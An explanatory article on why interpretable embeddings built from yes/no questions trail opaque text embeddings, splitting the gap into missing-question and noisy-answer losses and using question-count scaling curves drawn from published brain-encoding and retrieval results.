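# Missing questions or noisy answers: using scaling curves to explain why question-based text embeddings trail opaque ones

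## What the gap is and the two explanations for it

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. Texts whose lists are close together should have similar meanings, so a program can compare lists to search an archive, group documents by subject or find the passage that answers a query. Most embeddings in use today come from neural networks trained on very large collections of text and contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

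These embeddings perform well, but people can't interpret their entries. The fortieth entry for a news story might be 0.083, but no one chose what that entry should measure, and the network may spread a single property of the text over many entries. An embedding whose separate entries have no stated meaning is *opaque*. Although this hardly matters for an ordinary web search, it matters to a doctor or lawyer who has to explain why a system treated two cases as alike, and to a scientist who wants to know which properties of a text make a prediction work.

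Question-based embeddings offer a way round the problem. A language model answers a list of yes/no questions about the text, and the answers become the entries, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so each entry's meaning is clear from its question. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three questions: is the article about AI, is it about sports, and is it about food? For the sentence "Apple is a technology company", the answers are yes, no and no, so the vector (the ordered list of entries) is [1, 0, 0].

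The vector's faults are also easy to see. The sentence does not mention AI, so a strict judge would change the first answer to no, giving [0, 0, 0], the same vector as a sentence about the weather. The list also has no question about whether the text is about a company, which it plainly is. Even this three-entry vector has both a doubtful answer and a missing question, and these two faults are much harder to tell apart in a list of several thousand questions.

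A *question-defined representation* is a vector in which each entry is the answer to one natural-language question about the text. The *answerer* is the model that answers the questions. The *reader* is the downstream step that uses the vector. It may be a regression that predicts some measurement from the answers, or a cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For two yes/no vectors, the cosine is the number of questions to which both texts get a yes, divided by the square root of the product of their two yes-counts.

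Question-defined representations usually score below good opaque embeddings on the same task. The *gap* is the opaque embedding's score (the *reference score*) minus the question-defined representation's score, so its size depends on which opaque embedding is used.

### Two systems built from questions

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system called QA-Emb and tested it mainly on a neuroscience problem. Three people had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked activity in small regions of their brains called voxels, about 100,000 per person. The task was to predict each voxel's response from the words the person was hearing.

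The researchers generated the questions by giving six prompts to GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) made by OpenAI. Some prompts asked for questions that would help classify sentences in a first-person story, and one asked what the neuroscience and psychology literature suggested might matter for brain activity. Another showed GPT-4 sentences from the stories and questions already on the list, and asked for new questions to complement them. The prompts produced 674 questions, including "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" and "Is the sentence grammatically complex?"

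For each word in a story, two smaller LLMs, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, answered the questions about the ten words leading up to that point, and the researchers averaged their answers. They then used a two-stage regression. First, elastic net dropped questions that contributed little. Ridge regression then predicted the brain response as a weighted sum of the remaining answers, with a penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. Because the fMRI signal lags behind the words, the regression also used time-shifted copies of the answers.

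Readable questions make the weights easier to interpret. Benara and colleagues mapped the weight of a single question across the cortex and found that the question about physical settings carried weight in regions that earlier research had linked to the perception of places.

On two stories held back for testing, the predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.116 on average. This average includes all the voxels, which helps explain why it looks low, and the ones that QA-Emb predicts well lie in areas associated with language. The score was 5% higher than that of BERT, an older opaque model, and 7% lower than that of the best embedding from LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. Benara and colleagues give the shortfall against LLaMA as a percentage, which implies a LLaMA score near 0.125 and a gap near 0.009.

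Sun and colleagues wanted one list of questions that would work for any kind of text. They argued that prompting an LLM with example texts, as QA-Emb does, tends to produce generic questions, many of which have the answer yes for nearly every text. Their system, CQG-MBQA, is named for its two stages, contrastive question generation and multi-task binary question answering.

The first stage starts from 6.8 million varied texts. An opaque embedding model called AnglE converts each text to a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 5,000 groups of similar texts. For each group, GPT-4o-mini (a cheaper OpenAI model) receives 6 texts from inside the group, 18 from neighbouring groups and 18 from farther away. Its task is to write ten simple questions whose answer is yes for every text inside the group and no for every text outside it. The neighbouring texts matter most because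 they rule out questions too broad to separate similar groups. In Sun and colleagues' example, asking whether an animal lives in water doesn't separate whales and dolphins from sharks and rays, but asking whether it uses echolocation to navigate and hunt does.

GPT-4o-mini does not always follow the instruction, so a filter tests each new question by answering it for five more texts from the group and five from outside. The question's quality is the share of yes answers inside the group minus the share outside. For example, a question answered yes for all five texts inside and one of the five outside scores 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The system keeps up to four of the best questions per group and discards any that closely resemble a question it already has, which leaves 9,614 questions.

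Having an LLM answer that many questions about every text would be prohibitively expensive, so in the second stage GPT-4o-mini answers each question for only about 1,000 texts. The researchers then train a small classifier for each question to predict those answers from a text's AnglE embedding, and new texts need only the classifiers. On held-out texts, the classifiers matched GPT-4o-mini 96% of the time. That figure measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which can itself be wrong, and a classifier may also fail to reproduce a right answer.

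The main comparison uses the cosine similarity between two sentences' embeddings. Seven standard datasets supply pairs of sentences that people have rated for how similar they are in meaning, and the score is the rank correlation between the cosines and the human ratings, multiplied by 100. CQG-MBQA averaged 77.60 and AnglE 85.93, a gap of 8.33 points.

More recent systems keep much of this design. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, split the corpus into 40 clusters, split each of those into five, and repeat until there are four levels. The questions become narrower and more numerous at each level, from 861 at the second to 13,914 at the fourth. To see why two texts count as similar, a person can then read a few broad questions instead of many narrow ones. Small models still answer the questions, taking an opaque embedding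 as input and learning from an LLM's answers, now with 100 training texts per question. Oda and colleagues remark that researchers have not sufficiently studied how the number of questions relates to how specific they should be.

In medicine, *QIME* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) grounds the questions in an ontology, a structured catalogue of a field's concepts and the relations between them. It criticizes earlier systems for relying on surface contrasts between texts and overlooking specialist knowledge, which implies that the right questions are missing. That may well be true of medical text, but a low score alone cannot establish it, because bad answers to good questions would also produce a low score.

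### Coverage loss and noise loss

To separate the two explanations, imagine keeping the list of questions exactly as it is and replacing every answer with the correct one. The reader stays the same too, except that a regression would have to relearn its weights from the corrected answers. Call the result the *perfect-answer score*. The gap then splits into two terms:

gap = (reference score − perfect-answer score) + (perfect-answer score − observed score)

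The first bracket is the *coverage loss*, the part of the gap that would remain if every question were answered correctly. The second is the *noise loss*, the part that correct answers to the same questions would remove. The perfect-answer score cancels when the brackets are added, so the equation holds whatever that score is, and the only difficulty is finding it.

In the animal example, coverage loss occurs if the only question on the list is whether the animal lives in water. Whales and sharks then get the same vector, and no improvement in the answerer will separate them. Benara and colleagues' tests of how well LLMs answer yes/no questions provide a real example of noise loss. One good question was whether a text is about mathematics research, but the LLMs' accuracy on it fell close to the 50% that guessing would give. The texts for which the right answer was no came from other quantitative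 fields, such as chemistry, and were full of numbers and notation, and the LLMs said yes to most of them.

Coverage loss is broader than its name suggests because it includes any loss that correct answers would not fix. A yes/no answer cannot show that a text is slightly about health, and a plain cosine gives a trivial question the same weight as an important one. Both limitations count as coverage loss here even though no question is missing. The definitions also assume that every question has a correct answer, which is not always true. For example, two careful people could easily disagree about whether a text has "an emphasis on the importance of variables", which is one of the 9,614 questions in CQG-MBQA.

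Either term can also be negative. Noise loss might be negative for the Apple sentence, because the doubtful "yes" to the AI question places the text near other texts about technology, and correcting the answer removes that information. Coverage loss would be negative if a well-answered list of questions beat the opaque embedding.

To see why the split matters, suppose a court wants to find similar judgments and a retailer wants to find similar customer complaints. Each builds a question-defined representation that scores 77, while an opaque embedding scores 85.

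| | Court judgments | Customer complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 85 | 85 |
| Perfect-answer score | 78 | 84 |
| Observed score | 77 | 77 |
| Coverage loss | 7 | 1 |
| Noise loss | 1 | 7 |

The court's list asks about the parties, the subject of the dispute and the outcome, and its answerer hardly ever makes a mistake. But the list has no questions about procedure, which is much of what makes two judgments alike. A better answerer could gain the court one point at most, so the court needs someone who knows the law to write more questions. The retailer's list covers nearly everything that customers complain about, but its answerer is a small model that misreads sarcasm and negation. For example, it marks "not the first time this has arrived broken" as a first complaint. New questions could recover only one point, so the retailer should spend its money on a stronger model or on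 combining the answers of several.

The wrong choice can be expensive. Sun and colleagues estimated that, at the prices of the time, having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about the 8.8 million articles in a standard search collection would cost $244,551, and that using the larger GPT-4o would cost about $7.3 million. A court that mistook its coverage loss for noise loss could pay thirty times as much for its answers and gain only one point. Generating questions cost Sun and colleagues only $2.52, and testing them cost $1.92, but each new question also needs an answer for every text.

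Neither organisation could fill in the table, because the middle row requires correct answers to every question about every text. They can instead vary one thing at a time and see which change closes the gap. Adding questions while holding the answerer fixed gives a *question-count curve*, and improving the answers while holding the questions fixed gives an *answer-quality curve*. The court's score would climb as it added questions about procedure, but would change little with a better answerer. The retailer should find the opposite, but its score could also rise as its list grew, even if no questions were missing. A new question that nearly repeats an old one adds no content, but it gives the reader a second attempt at the same answer, and with enough repeats the errors start to average out. Both organisations therefore also need to vary the number of questions and the quality of the answers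 together.

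## Fixing the comparison before drawing any curve

Every score on a question-count or answer-quality curve has to be compared with the reference score. If the two scores come from different setups, part of the gap comes from the setup rather than the questions or answers. Before drawing a curve, the researcher therefore has to choose the opaque model, the layer that supplies its embedding (an LLM processes text in a stack of layers, any of which can supply one), the reader and how to tune it, the split between training and test texts, the input length, and the metric. The QA-Emb paper reports scores for dozens of opaque setups, so it can be used to see how much these choices matter.

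### How a time delay changes the sign of the gap

Benara and colleagues tried 4, 8 and 12 delays (time-shifted copies of every entry). They tested opaque embeddings from BERT and from five layers of each of three LLaMA models, which gave fifteen LLaMA embeddings.

With 8 delays, QA-Emb with all 674 questions averages 0.116 across the three listeners, compared with 0.111 for the best single opaque embedding. With 4 delays, the best opaque embedding averages 0.121 and outperforms QA-Emb.

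| Opaque setup | Opaque score | QA-Emb score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single embedding, 8 delays | 0.111 | 0.116 | −0.005 |
| Best single embedding, 4 delays | 0.121 | 0.116 (8 delays) | 0.005 |
| Setup chosen for each listener by cross-validation | about 0.125 | 0.116 | about 0.009 |

The middle row is an uneven comparison, since QA-Emb might also improve with 4 delays but its detailed scores cover only 8. The last row, the published comparison with its 7% deficit, is the fairest of the three because it uses cross-validation to choose settings. Cross-validation repeatedly sets aside part of the training data, fits the reader on the rest and keeps the settings that best predict the part set aside, so the test stories play no role in the choice. In the first two rows, the opaque embedding is the one with the highest of sixteen noisy scores on the test stories, so its lead is partly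 luck.

Embedding width probably explains much of the delay effect. Each delay adds a full copy of the vector, so LLaMA-2 7B, with 4,096 entries, gives the regression 16,384 columns at 4 delays and 32,768 at 8, while the training data have only 27,449 time points. QA-Emb has just 5,392 columns at 8 delays. When the delays double from 4 to 8, BERT, with 768 entries, drops from 0.111 to 0.109, but layer 12 of LLaMA-2 7B drops from 0.121 to 0.108. A regression can still score well with more columns than time points. LLaMA-2 70B has 32,768 columns at 4 delays, and one of its layers ties for the best score at that setting.

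### The reference moves

A better opaque model raises the reference score, which increases coverage loss by the same amount. Noise loss stays the same because it does not involve the reference. For example, the retailer's list had a coverage loss of 1 and a noise loss of 7 when the opaque model scored 85. If a new opaque model scores 92, the coverage loss becomes 8, and missing questions now look like the bigger problem even though neither the questions nor the answers have changed.

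Changing the size of the opaque model can easily move its score by more than the gap under study. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) compared opaque models on the same kind of podcast data in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*. Going from 125 million to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) improved the correlation by about 15%, roughly twice QA-Emb's deficit. The gains stopped beyond 30 billion, and they suspected that width was again the cause. The 66-billion-parameter model in their main family produces embeddings with 9,216 entries. With four delays, that makes 36,864 columns, more than the roughly 33,000 data points.

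More recent results put the plateau at a much smaller model size. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, tested three model families on nine listeners and found that models with 3 billion parameters did as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion and 14-billion versions had the same average score, and the 1.5-billion version scored 0.07 lower. These scores are correlations divided by an estimate of the best achievable correlation, so the 0.07 difference can't be compared with QA-Emb's 0.009. Using a very small opaque model will therefore make the questions look better by comparison, while moving from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters may change nothing. Most methods of compressing a model left the scores unchanged, but one called GPTQ consistently lowered them.

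The reference also depends on how the opaque model was trained. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) found higher correlations for models trained to follow instructions than for their base versions. The opaque model can also be trained on brain recordings. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) found that prediction improved with the number of stories used for fine-tuning at 176 of 219 language-responsive electrodes. Because such a model has learned from brain data, a question list that has not been fitted to any is at a disadvantage that has little to do with missing content.

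The best layer varies too much for a fixed rule. Antonello and colleagues found it about three-quarters of the way through the OPT models but relatively early in LLaMA, and *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* favours the middle layers. It is safest to choose the layer once by cross-validation and keep it fixed for the whole curve.

Input length is harder to settle. *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) followed up QA-Emb with only 35 questions, and this time the questions outperformed LLaMA, by 12.0% on average. Both methods received ten words at a time. A reviewer objected in *Open reviews* (2026) that this limit handicaps an LLM, which can use much longer passages, but did not expect longer ones to help hugely.

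But longer passages can also inflate the score. Antonello and colleagues gave models up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of context, so a short context occurred only near the start of a scan. Some voxels drift during the first minute of a scan, and the regression learned to predict that drift from context length. This raised measured performance by up to 20%, mostly in early auditory areas, so the team discarded the first 100 seconds of each test story. More context also doesn't always help. In *SCRIBE* (2026), which predicts brain responses from interpretable features, the average correlation for nouns was 0.093 without context, 0.126 with a context window of 10 and 0.118 with a window of 50. Giving both methods the same passage is a sensible default, provided the researcher repeats the comparison at one longer length.

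### Refitting the reader at every point

A regression has to learn one weight per question from a limited number of texts, and it learns each weight imperfectly. For ordinary least squares with *n* training texts and *p* normally distributed entries, the expected squared error on new texts is

σ² × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

where σ² is the variance that even the best weights would leave unexplained. Yes/no answers aren't normally distributed, but the formula gives a fair idea of the cost. With 1,000 texts and 100 questions, the error is 1.11σ². With 500 questions it is 2.00σ². The 400 extra questions would have to remove about 44% of the unexplained variance just to break even, so a question-count curve can flatten or fall while the new questions are still adding real content.

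The penalty in ridge regression, λ times the sum of the squared weights, reduces the problem, but the best λ depends on the list of questions. Suppose a researcher replaces one question with ten identical copies. Ridge spreads the old weight *w* evenly, *w*/10 on each copy, so the penalty falls from λ*w*² to λ*w*²/10. A λ tuned for the original list is now ten times too weak. Better answers also change the best λ, because a reliable answer should get a larger weight than a noisy one.

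This is why the reader needs refitting and retuning at every point of every curve. The procedure stays fixed, with the same candidate penalties, candidate delays and cross-validation folds each time. The candidates should also cover a wide enough range. Benara and colleagues tried twelve values of λ between 10 and 10,000, and if cross-validation keeps selecting the largest, the reader probably needs a stronger penalty. Folds should keep whole stories together, because neighbouring moments in a story resemble each other and a random split would put near-copies of the test data into training.

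The amount of training data is also part of the setup. When Singh and colleagues trained on only five stories, about 75 minutes of listening, the 35-question model's lead over the best baseline grew to 43.4%. They attribute this to the model's compactness, which fits the formula above. The reviewer in *Open reviews* pointed out that the 35 questions had apparently been chosen using the full training set. If so, the five-story model also relied on data from other stories. Choosing the questions is part of fitting the reader, so the researcher has to repeat it using only the data in each training set.

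The same reviewer suggested cutting the LLaMA embedding down to 35 entries with the same selection method. If the short opaque vector did just as well on little data, the advantage would come from having few entries rather than from the questions being readable. This control is easy to run, and I'd want to see it before concluding that any short list of questions outperforms an opaque embedding.

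A plain cosine has no weights to learn, so it can't overfit, but it also can't down-weight a bad question. For example, if every text gets ten yes answers, a pair of texts that shares eight of them has a cosine of 0.8, and a pair that shares six has a cosine of 0.6. If irrelevant questions then give each text ten more yes answers, the first pair might by chance share two of these and the second pair six. The cosines become 10/20 = 0.5 and 12/20 = 0.6, which reverses the ranking. A regression with enough data would have given the irrelevant questions weights near zero.

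A falling curve therefore likely comes from too little training data when the scores come from a regression, and from irrelevant or badly answered questions when they come from a cosine. The cosine also favours opaque embeddings, because many embedding models, including AnglE, are trained on pairs of texts to make their cosines track similarity. The answers in CQG-MBQA were not trained that way, which may explain some of its 8.33-point gap.

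A middle way is to multiply each answer by a learned weight before taking the cosine, which can reduce a question's influence or reverse its sign. Benara and colleagues did this in a small search experiment, but they had to learn 2,000 weights from about 1,000 training queries, which brings back the risk of overfitting. They did not report the unweighted cosine, so we don't know how much the weights helped.

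### Testing whether the opaque score is a ceiling

The 35-question result shows that a list of questions can score higher than the reference, so the reference score is not the most that any representation could achieve. An opaque embedding compresses a text to suit its own training objective and may drop details that a question picks up directly.

Brain data do have a ceiling, which comes from noise in the recordings. Antonello and colleagues estimated it by playing one test story ten times and averaging the responses. The highest correlation a perfect model could reach is

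1 / √(1 + (1/N) × (noise power / signal power))

where *N* is the number of repeats. For a voxel with ten times as much noise as signal, the limit is 0.30 with one playing and 0.71 with ten. They found their model close to the limit in the precuneus and higher auditory cortex, but well short of it in the angular gyrus, an area associated with high-level meaning. For human similarity ratings, agreement between raters plays the same role.

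To find out whether the answers hold anything that the reader can't get from the opaque embedding, add them to it. Fit the reader to the embedding alone, fit it again to the embedding and answers together, and compare the two on held-out texts. The reviewer in *Open reviews* recommended banded ridge for this, which gives each group of entries its own penalty:

squared error + λ₁ × (sum of squared embedding weights) + λ₂ × (sum of squared answer weights)

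With one shared penalty, thousands of embedding entries could outweigh a few hundred answers. With separate penalties, cross-validation can raise λ₂ until the answers have no influence, which leaves the embedding-only model, so the combined model should score about the same as that model or better. Its gain over the embedding alone is the answers' unique contribution, and its gain over the answers alone is the embedding's.

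Alternatively, stacked regression fits the two models separately and averages their predictions, using weights learned from held-out data. Antonello and colleagues used it to add a speech model, Whisper, to LLaMA. Prediction improved mainly in auditory cortex, where the sound of the words matters, so even a strong text embedding lacked some useful information.

A representation that scores badly alone can still improve results when combined with another. In the search experiment, QA-Emb reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.45 (a score of 1 means that the right document always comes first), far below the 0.77 of BM-25, a standard word-matching formula. Together they reached 0.80. The same test can be applied to opaque embeddings, although BM-25 is not one.

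Adding the answers to an opaque embedding can raise the score even if they contain no new information, because the two may make different errors that partly cancel. A useful comparison is to add a second opaque embedding of the same width as the answers. If that raises the score as much, the gain isn't specific to the answers. In CQG-MBQA, the answers come from classifiers whose only input is the AnglE embedding, so they can't contain anything about a text that AnglE lost. They could still help by putting the information AnglE kept into a form that a linear model can use.

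If the combined score rises, the opaque score was not a ceiling, so a gap of zero would not mean the question list is complete. If it stays the same, the answers add nothing this reader can use, though better answers to the same questions might still add something.

### Putting an interval on the gap

Benara and colleagues give standard errors below 0.001, but these describe variation across voxels, so they don't show that a gap of 0.005 is reliable. The errors are small because there are so many voxels, all of which come from three people who heard the same two test stories. The voxels aren't predicted separately either, since the regression predicts 100 summary patterns of brain activity and reconstructs every voxel from those.

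Layer 18 of LLaMA-2 7B is one of the embeddings that average 0.111 with 8 delays. Its score minus QA-Emb's is −0.008 for the first listener, −0.021 for the second and 0.012 for the third, with a mean of −0.006 and a standard error of 0.010. With only three people, a 95% interval from the *t* distribution runs from about −0.047 to 0.036, which includes every gap in the table above.

In the later study, LLaMA also did better for the third listener. According to the reviewer in *Open reviews*, the 35 questions did better for the first two, but their advantage for the second listener disappeared when the comparison covered all voxels instead of the 100 summary patterns. Oota and colleagues used a better method, comparing models person by person with paired *t*-tests over nine listeners.

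Uncertainty comes from the choice of texts as well as the choice of people, and a bootstrap works well for estimating it. Each round draws whole stories at random with replacement, as many as in the original test set, and computes the gap between the two representations' scores on them. After about a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps is the interval. Both representations must be scored on the same stories in each round, because a hard story lowers both scores and its difficulty largely cancels in the subtraction. Two test stories are far too few for this, so a researcher with QA-Emb's data would do better to hold out each of the 80 or so training stories in turn.

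For questions, the spread can be estimated by drawing several random lists of the same length and refitting the reader to each. This estimate becomes too small as the lists approach the size of the pool, because they share most of their questions. With lists of 600 questions from a pool of 674, the spread for a simple average over questions would be only a third of its proper size (the factor is √(1 − 600/674)). At 674 it would be zero. Running the question generator again from scratch to get new pools solves this problem.

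A claim about question-defined representations in general has to account for all three kinds of variation, so each repetition has to redraw people, stories and question lists together. The court from the earlier example has no listeners to resample, and if it only wants to know how its own list performs, it can keep the questions fixed and resample just the judgments.

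## Drawing the question-count curve

To draw a question-count curve, a researcher starts with a large pool of questions, gets an answer to each one for every text, and stores the answers in a table with one row per text and one column per question. A shorter list of questions is a subset of the columns, so trying hundreds of lists only requires refitting the reader for each one.

Reusing stored answers also keeps the answerer fixed. Sun and colleagues put up to 20 questions in each prompt to GPT-4o-mini, and the answer to one question could depend on the others in the prompt. If the researcher wrote new prompts for each list of questions, the answers might change along with the number of questions, and the curve would reflect both changes.

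### Random nested lists

For a pool of 674 questions like QA-Emb's, the researcher shuffles the columns and takes the first 21, then the first 42, 84, 168, 337 and finally all 674, roughly doubling the list each time. Score curves usually climb steeply at first and then slow down, so evenly spaced sizes such as 100, 200 and 300 would put most of the points on the flat part and miss the climb between 0 and 100.

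Each list contains all the shorter lists from the same shuffle, which makes the gain from one size to the next easier to measure. Suppose that scores for lists of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 2.0 points from draw to draw, and scores for lists of 200 have one of 1.5. If the researcher draws the two lists separately, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

√(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points

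With nested lists, an unusually good set of 100 questions is also half of the 200, so the two scores tend to be high or low together. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference falls to

√(2.0² + 1.5² − 2 × 0.8 × 2.0 × 1.5) = 1.2 points

After 20 shuffles, the average gain has a standard error of 0.27 points instead of 0.56.

The researcher refits and retunes the reader for every list, then plots the mean score at each size and the standard deviation across shuffles. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of shuffles gives the standard error of the mean. A logarithmic horizontal axis works best because each doubling in size takes up the same width, which makes a slowdown easy to see. The researcher also draws the reference score as a horizontal line on the same plot.

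Cosine similarity is undefined for a text that gets no yes answers, because its vector contains only zeros and the formula divides by zero. This is more common with short question lists. If each question gets a yes for 5% of texts, independently of the others, about a third of texts get no yes from 21 questions, and about 1% get none from 84. The researcher has to choose a rule for these cases, such as counting the similarity as zero, and use it for the whole curve. It may also be wise to leave the shortest lists out of any fitted curve, since their low scores come partly from this rule.

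### Lists ordered by usefulness

A researcher could put the most useful questions first instead of shuffling them. The resulting curve rises faster, sometimes much faster, but it can't show whether more questions would help.

If ten questions in a pool of 100 add one point each and the other 90 add nothing, a random list of ten gains one point on average and a random list of 50 gains five. The random curve climbs in a straight line to the end of the pool. An ordered curve, with the useful questions first, gains all ten points from the first ten questions and is flat from there on. Another 100 questions from the same source could add ten more points if they included ten useful ones on new subjects. The random curve suggests this possibility because the next question in a shuffled pool resembles the next one the source would produce, whereas someone who saw only the ordered curve might conclude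 that the list was complete.

The ordered curve is the right one for finding how few questions are enough. Benara and colleagues drew one for the third listener in their brain study by running elastic net with 20 penalties between 0.001 and 1, since a stronger penalty leaves fewer questions. With 29 questions, the average correlation was 0.122, compared with 0.118 for Eng1000, an older readable representation whose 985 entries measure how often words occur near specific other words. The full list of 674 questions reached 0.141 with 8 delays, so about 4% of the questions gave 87% of the score.

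That is useful because a new text needs only 29 answers. But elastic net selected those questions from a pool of 674, using the answers to all of them and the brain recordings, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could reach 0.122 by writing only 29 questions.

Twenty-nine may not be the minimum. The selected questions include "Does the sentence mention a specific location or place?" and "Does the sentence reference a specific location or place?", which are the same question in different words. The 29 questions also may not cover the properties that matter most to the brain. The reviewer in *Open reviews* argues that rotating the later set of 35 questions, so that each new entry is a mixture of the old ones, would leave the predictions unchanged but give completely different weights. A very different list might therefore predict just as well.

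Ordering the questions also creates a risk of overfitting, because some useless questions will look useful by chance. With 1,000 training texts, a useless question's correlation with the outcome has a standard deviation of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. Among 674 unrelated useless questions, the largest correlation would be around 0.10. If the researcher ranks questions on the same texts that supply the final score, these chance correlations will inflate the curve. Each cross-validation fold therefore needs its own ranking.

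### Published curves and where they flatten

Sun and colleagues varied the number of questions in CQG-MBQA by shortening its vector of 9,614 answers. The sentence-similarity score rose as questions were added, then levelled off near 3,000. If an LLM answered every question, stopping there would cut the cost by more than two-thirds.

They describe only one way of shortening the vector and no random draws, so it is hard to tell how much the figure of 3,000 depends on the order of the questions. The order could matter because the system drops any question that closely resembles an earlier one. When GPT-4o-mini writes a broad question for many groups of texts, only the first version is kept. If the vector keeps the questions in that order, broad questions will be concentrated near the start, and the curve may flatten earlier than it would with questions drawn at random.

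A plateau on one task is also weak evidence about another. Oda and colleagues tested their hierarchical questions on similarity, clustering and retrieval. The clustering score, V-measure, reflects how well automatic groups of texts match known categories. The retrieval score, nDCG@10, is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results. All scores below use a threshold of 0.5, so an entry is 1 if the classifier gives "yes" a probability above 0.5.

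| | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 861 questions | 74.28 | 32.61 | 16.71 |
| 3,462 questions | 78.77 | 36.93 | 27.29 |
| 13,914 questions | 79.27 | 38.04 | 31.62 |
| AnglE (reference score) | 85.93 | 42.11 | 56.19 |

The similarity scores agree with Sun and colleagues' plateau, since going from 3,462 questions to 13,914 adds only half a point. But the same step adds 4.33 points to retrieval. This makes sense because a search system has to pick a few documents out of thousands, which requires finer distinctions than rating pairs of sentences. A researcher who stopped at 3,000 questions because the similarity curve had flattened would lose much of the retrieval gain.

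Because the questions also become more specific from level to level, these scores are only a stand-in for a proper question-count curve.

### Extrapolating to an unlimited number of questions

A simple formula for a curve that rises and flattens is

S(m) = S∞ − A × m^(−a)

Here *m* is the number of questions and S∞ is the plateau, the score that the curve approaches as *m* grows without limit. The term A × m^(−a) is the gap between the score at *m* questions and the plateau. *A* sets the size of the gap, and *a* sets how quickly it shrinks as *m* grows.

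Oda and colleagues' counts happen to make the formula easy to fit, because each step multiplies the number of questions by about 4.02. Every such step multiplies the distance still to go by the same factor, r = 4.02^(−a). The gains therefore shrink by that factor too, and form a geometric series. If the latest gain is *g*, all future gains add up to

g × r / (1 − r)

For similarity, the gains are 78.77 − 74.28 = 4.49 and 79.27 − 78.77 = 0.50, so r = 0.50 / 4.49 = 0.11. Future gains add up to 0.50 × 0.11 / 0.89, or about 0.06 points, which puts the plateau at 79.3.

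| | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from 861 to 3,462 questions | 4.49 | 4.32 | 10.58 |
| Gain from 3,462 to 13,914 questions | 0.50 | 1.11 | 4.33 |
| Ratio of gains, *r* | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Exponent, *a* | 1.58 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| All future gains | 0.06 | 0.38 | 3.00 |
| Plateau, S∞ | 79.3 | 38.4 | 34.6 |
| Gap at 13,914 questions | 6.66 | 4.07 | 24.57 |
| Share of that gap that more questions would close | 1% | 9% | 12% |

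This is a new calculation from the published scores, and Oda and colleagues make no such claim. It fits three unknowns to three points without error bars, so the curve would pass exactly through the points even if the formula were wrong.

Even the small gains in the table would take a great many questions. The next step for retrieval would need about 56,000 questions and add 1.8 points, and the one after that would need about 225,000 and add 0.7. Distinct questions would also get harder to find. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten questions per cluster at every level, but the filter for near-duplicates removed 57% of them at the second level, 65% at the third and 72% at the fourth.

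Oda and colleagues report another system that can test the fit, a rebuilt CQG-MBQA with 16,419 questions about as specific as those at their deepest level. For that many questions, the formula predicts 79.28 for similarity, 38.10 for clustering and 31.92 for retrieval. The actual scores were 79.28, 38.16 and 30.93. The first two predictions are very close, but the curves are so flat by then that a close match is easy to get. The actual retrieval score is about a point below the prediction, and also below the score for 13,914 questions.

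The retrieval plateau depends heavily on the score at 13,914 questions. It would be 32.1 if that score were one point lower and 38.0 if it were one point higher. Both values are at least 18 points below AnglE, so the conclusion that more questions of this kind won't close the gap is much more reliable than the 12% figure.

The formula predicts poorly at the other end of the curve. Oda and colleagues' first level has 40 clusters, and so at most 400 questions before filtering. If the count there were again about a quarter of the next level's, around 214 questions would remain, and the formula would predict 34.0 for similarity and an impossible −9.1 for retrieval. The real scores were 66.94 and 6.39. The retrieval fit would work only if the filter had kept nearly all 400 questions, which is unlikely because it removed more than half at every other level. The gains don't seem to shrink by a constant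 factor. For similarity, they fall from 7.34 to 4.49 and then much more sharply to 0.50. If this continues, the real plateaus will be slightly lower than the fitted ones.

The fits also differ between individual datasets. On ArguAna, where the task is finding the best counterargument to a given argument, a separate fit gives a plateau of 60.0, which would close 45% of the gap to AnglE. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, the plateau is 20.7, which would close only 8%. The six retrieval datasets' separately fitted plateaus average 35.7, about a point higher than the plateau fitted to their average scores. One of the similarity datasets can't be fitted this way because its score fell from 81.32 to 80.23 at the last step.

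A researcher with a proper set of shuffles can do much better. Using six or more list sizes leaves extra points to test the formula, and fitting each shuffle separately gives a range of plateaus. It also helps to fit the formula without the largest list and check whether it predicts that list's score. If the formula can't predict the score after one doubling, there is little reason to trust it for an unlimited number of questions.

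### A plateau below the reference score

When a curve flattens below the reference score, more questions of the same kind won't close the gap, as long as the answerer and reader stay the same. Even if thousands of extra questions don't help, the remaining gap isn't necessarily noise loss, because the list may still be missing questions of a different kind.

The earlier court example shows why this doesn't follow. A generator that produces no questions about procedure could add thousands more about the parties and the outcome, and the curve would flatten because they all cover the same information. Adding the first question about procedure might then raise the score immediately. The plateau is specific to one source of questions, and a different source may plateau at a higher score.

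The way the system turns questions into a vector can also set the plateau. Tang and colleagues built medical embeddings from one list of 8,855 questions in three ways. With a trained classifier answering each question, the average retrieval score was 32.15. They then replaced the classifiers with MedEmbed, an opaque medical embedding model, which compared the wording of each question with the text. Setting the 256 closest questions to 1 and the rest to 0 raised the score to 38.03. Choosing the 256 so that they also differed from one another raised it to 41.10. MedEmbed itself scored 49.37, so the gap shrank from 17.22 points to 8.27 with no new questions. In clustering, the third version scored slightly higher than MedEmbed, 44.90 against 44.58.

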